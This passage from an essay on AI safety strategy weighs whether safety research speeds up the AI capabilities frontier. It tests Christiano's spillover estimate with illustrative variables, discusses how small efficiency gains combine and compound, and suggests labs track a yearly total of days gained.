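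One critic replied that some of the most valuable ideas, including RLHF, came from people worried about safety. Christiano answered that the field has always overrated clever ideas and underrated spending more on larger models. His estimate leaves out the founding of new labs and capabilities work that safety-minded people did on purpose, such as training GPT-3.

The invented discovery can also be used to check Christiano's estimate. His one per cent of a year is 3.7 days. With *q* at 0.5, a single 1.1-fold saving brings the frontier forward by five to seven days once growth in computing is included. His estimate can therefore be right only if all safety research produces less than one spillover of this size a year that gets used, or if rivals would nearly always have found the same savings soon anyway. That was believable in 2023, but it is harder to be confident of it now, because a lab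 can run thousands of automated researchers.

The estimate is also an average over all safety research, most of which has no effect on capabilities. It is a good reason not to avoid whole fields of safety research for fear of spillovers, but it is little help in deciding whether to use a particular method that a lab already knows is valuable.

### What nobody can measure

A lab can measure the saving, and better records could narrow the range for *d* and *q*. But nobody can measure *V* or *H*, because both depend on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. *V* also depends on whether the lab will behave well when it has a lead, and *H* also depends on what the world would have done with an extra month. If society would have used the month to write better laws and test models more thoroughly, *H* is large. If developers would instead have built up more computing power and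 then advanced faster, as Christiano expects, part of the delay would disappear and *q* would be smaller. *F* is partly measurable, since a lab can count the dollars but not how much risk they remove.

The people who fill in these numbers usually work for the lab that stands to gain. Another participant in the discussion with Christiano argued that, because of commercial incentives and wishful thinking, researchers should follow a rule of minimizing capability gains instead of weighing each case. The worry is reasonable, but a strict rule would prevent some useful safety work. A lab could reduce its bias by having outsiders choose *V* and *H* before anyone knows which discovery will be weighed.

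### Why small gains add up

Ten savings of 1.1 would probably combine to less than their product, a factor of 2.6. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the innovations they had tested, the total saving was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7-fold. If the ten discoveries overlapped to the same degree, they would give a factor of about 1.9. With *G* at 6 and *q* at 0.5, a lab that used ten a year would bring the frontier forward by five to eight weeks every year, although no single decision would account for more than about six days.

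Conjecture's post argues that small gains compound, so an early one has a much larger effect later. A defender of the post gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows by 20 per cent a year to $12.4 billion after ten years. But if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money remains the same share of the total. Critics in the comments pointed out that when progress is exponential, a gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, which is the time everyone else would have needed to make that gain.

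The critics are right about exponential growth, but progress could be faster than exponential if better AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the rate of progress rises with the square of capability. A 10 per cent gain in capability then cuts the remaining time to any milestone far above current capability by about 9 per cent. That is more than five months if five years remain, and about one month if one year remains. Under those conditions, early gains matter more, and the figures above are too low.

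A lab that approves capability gains one at a time could do a good deal of harm even if no single decision looked important. It could avoid this by keeping a running total of how many days it has probably brought the frontier forward, and setting a yearly limit in advance. It should test the methods together, because adding up the time saved by each one separately would overstate the total.
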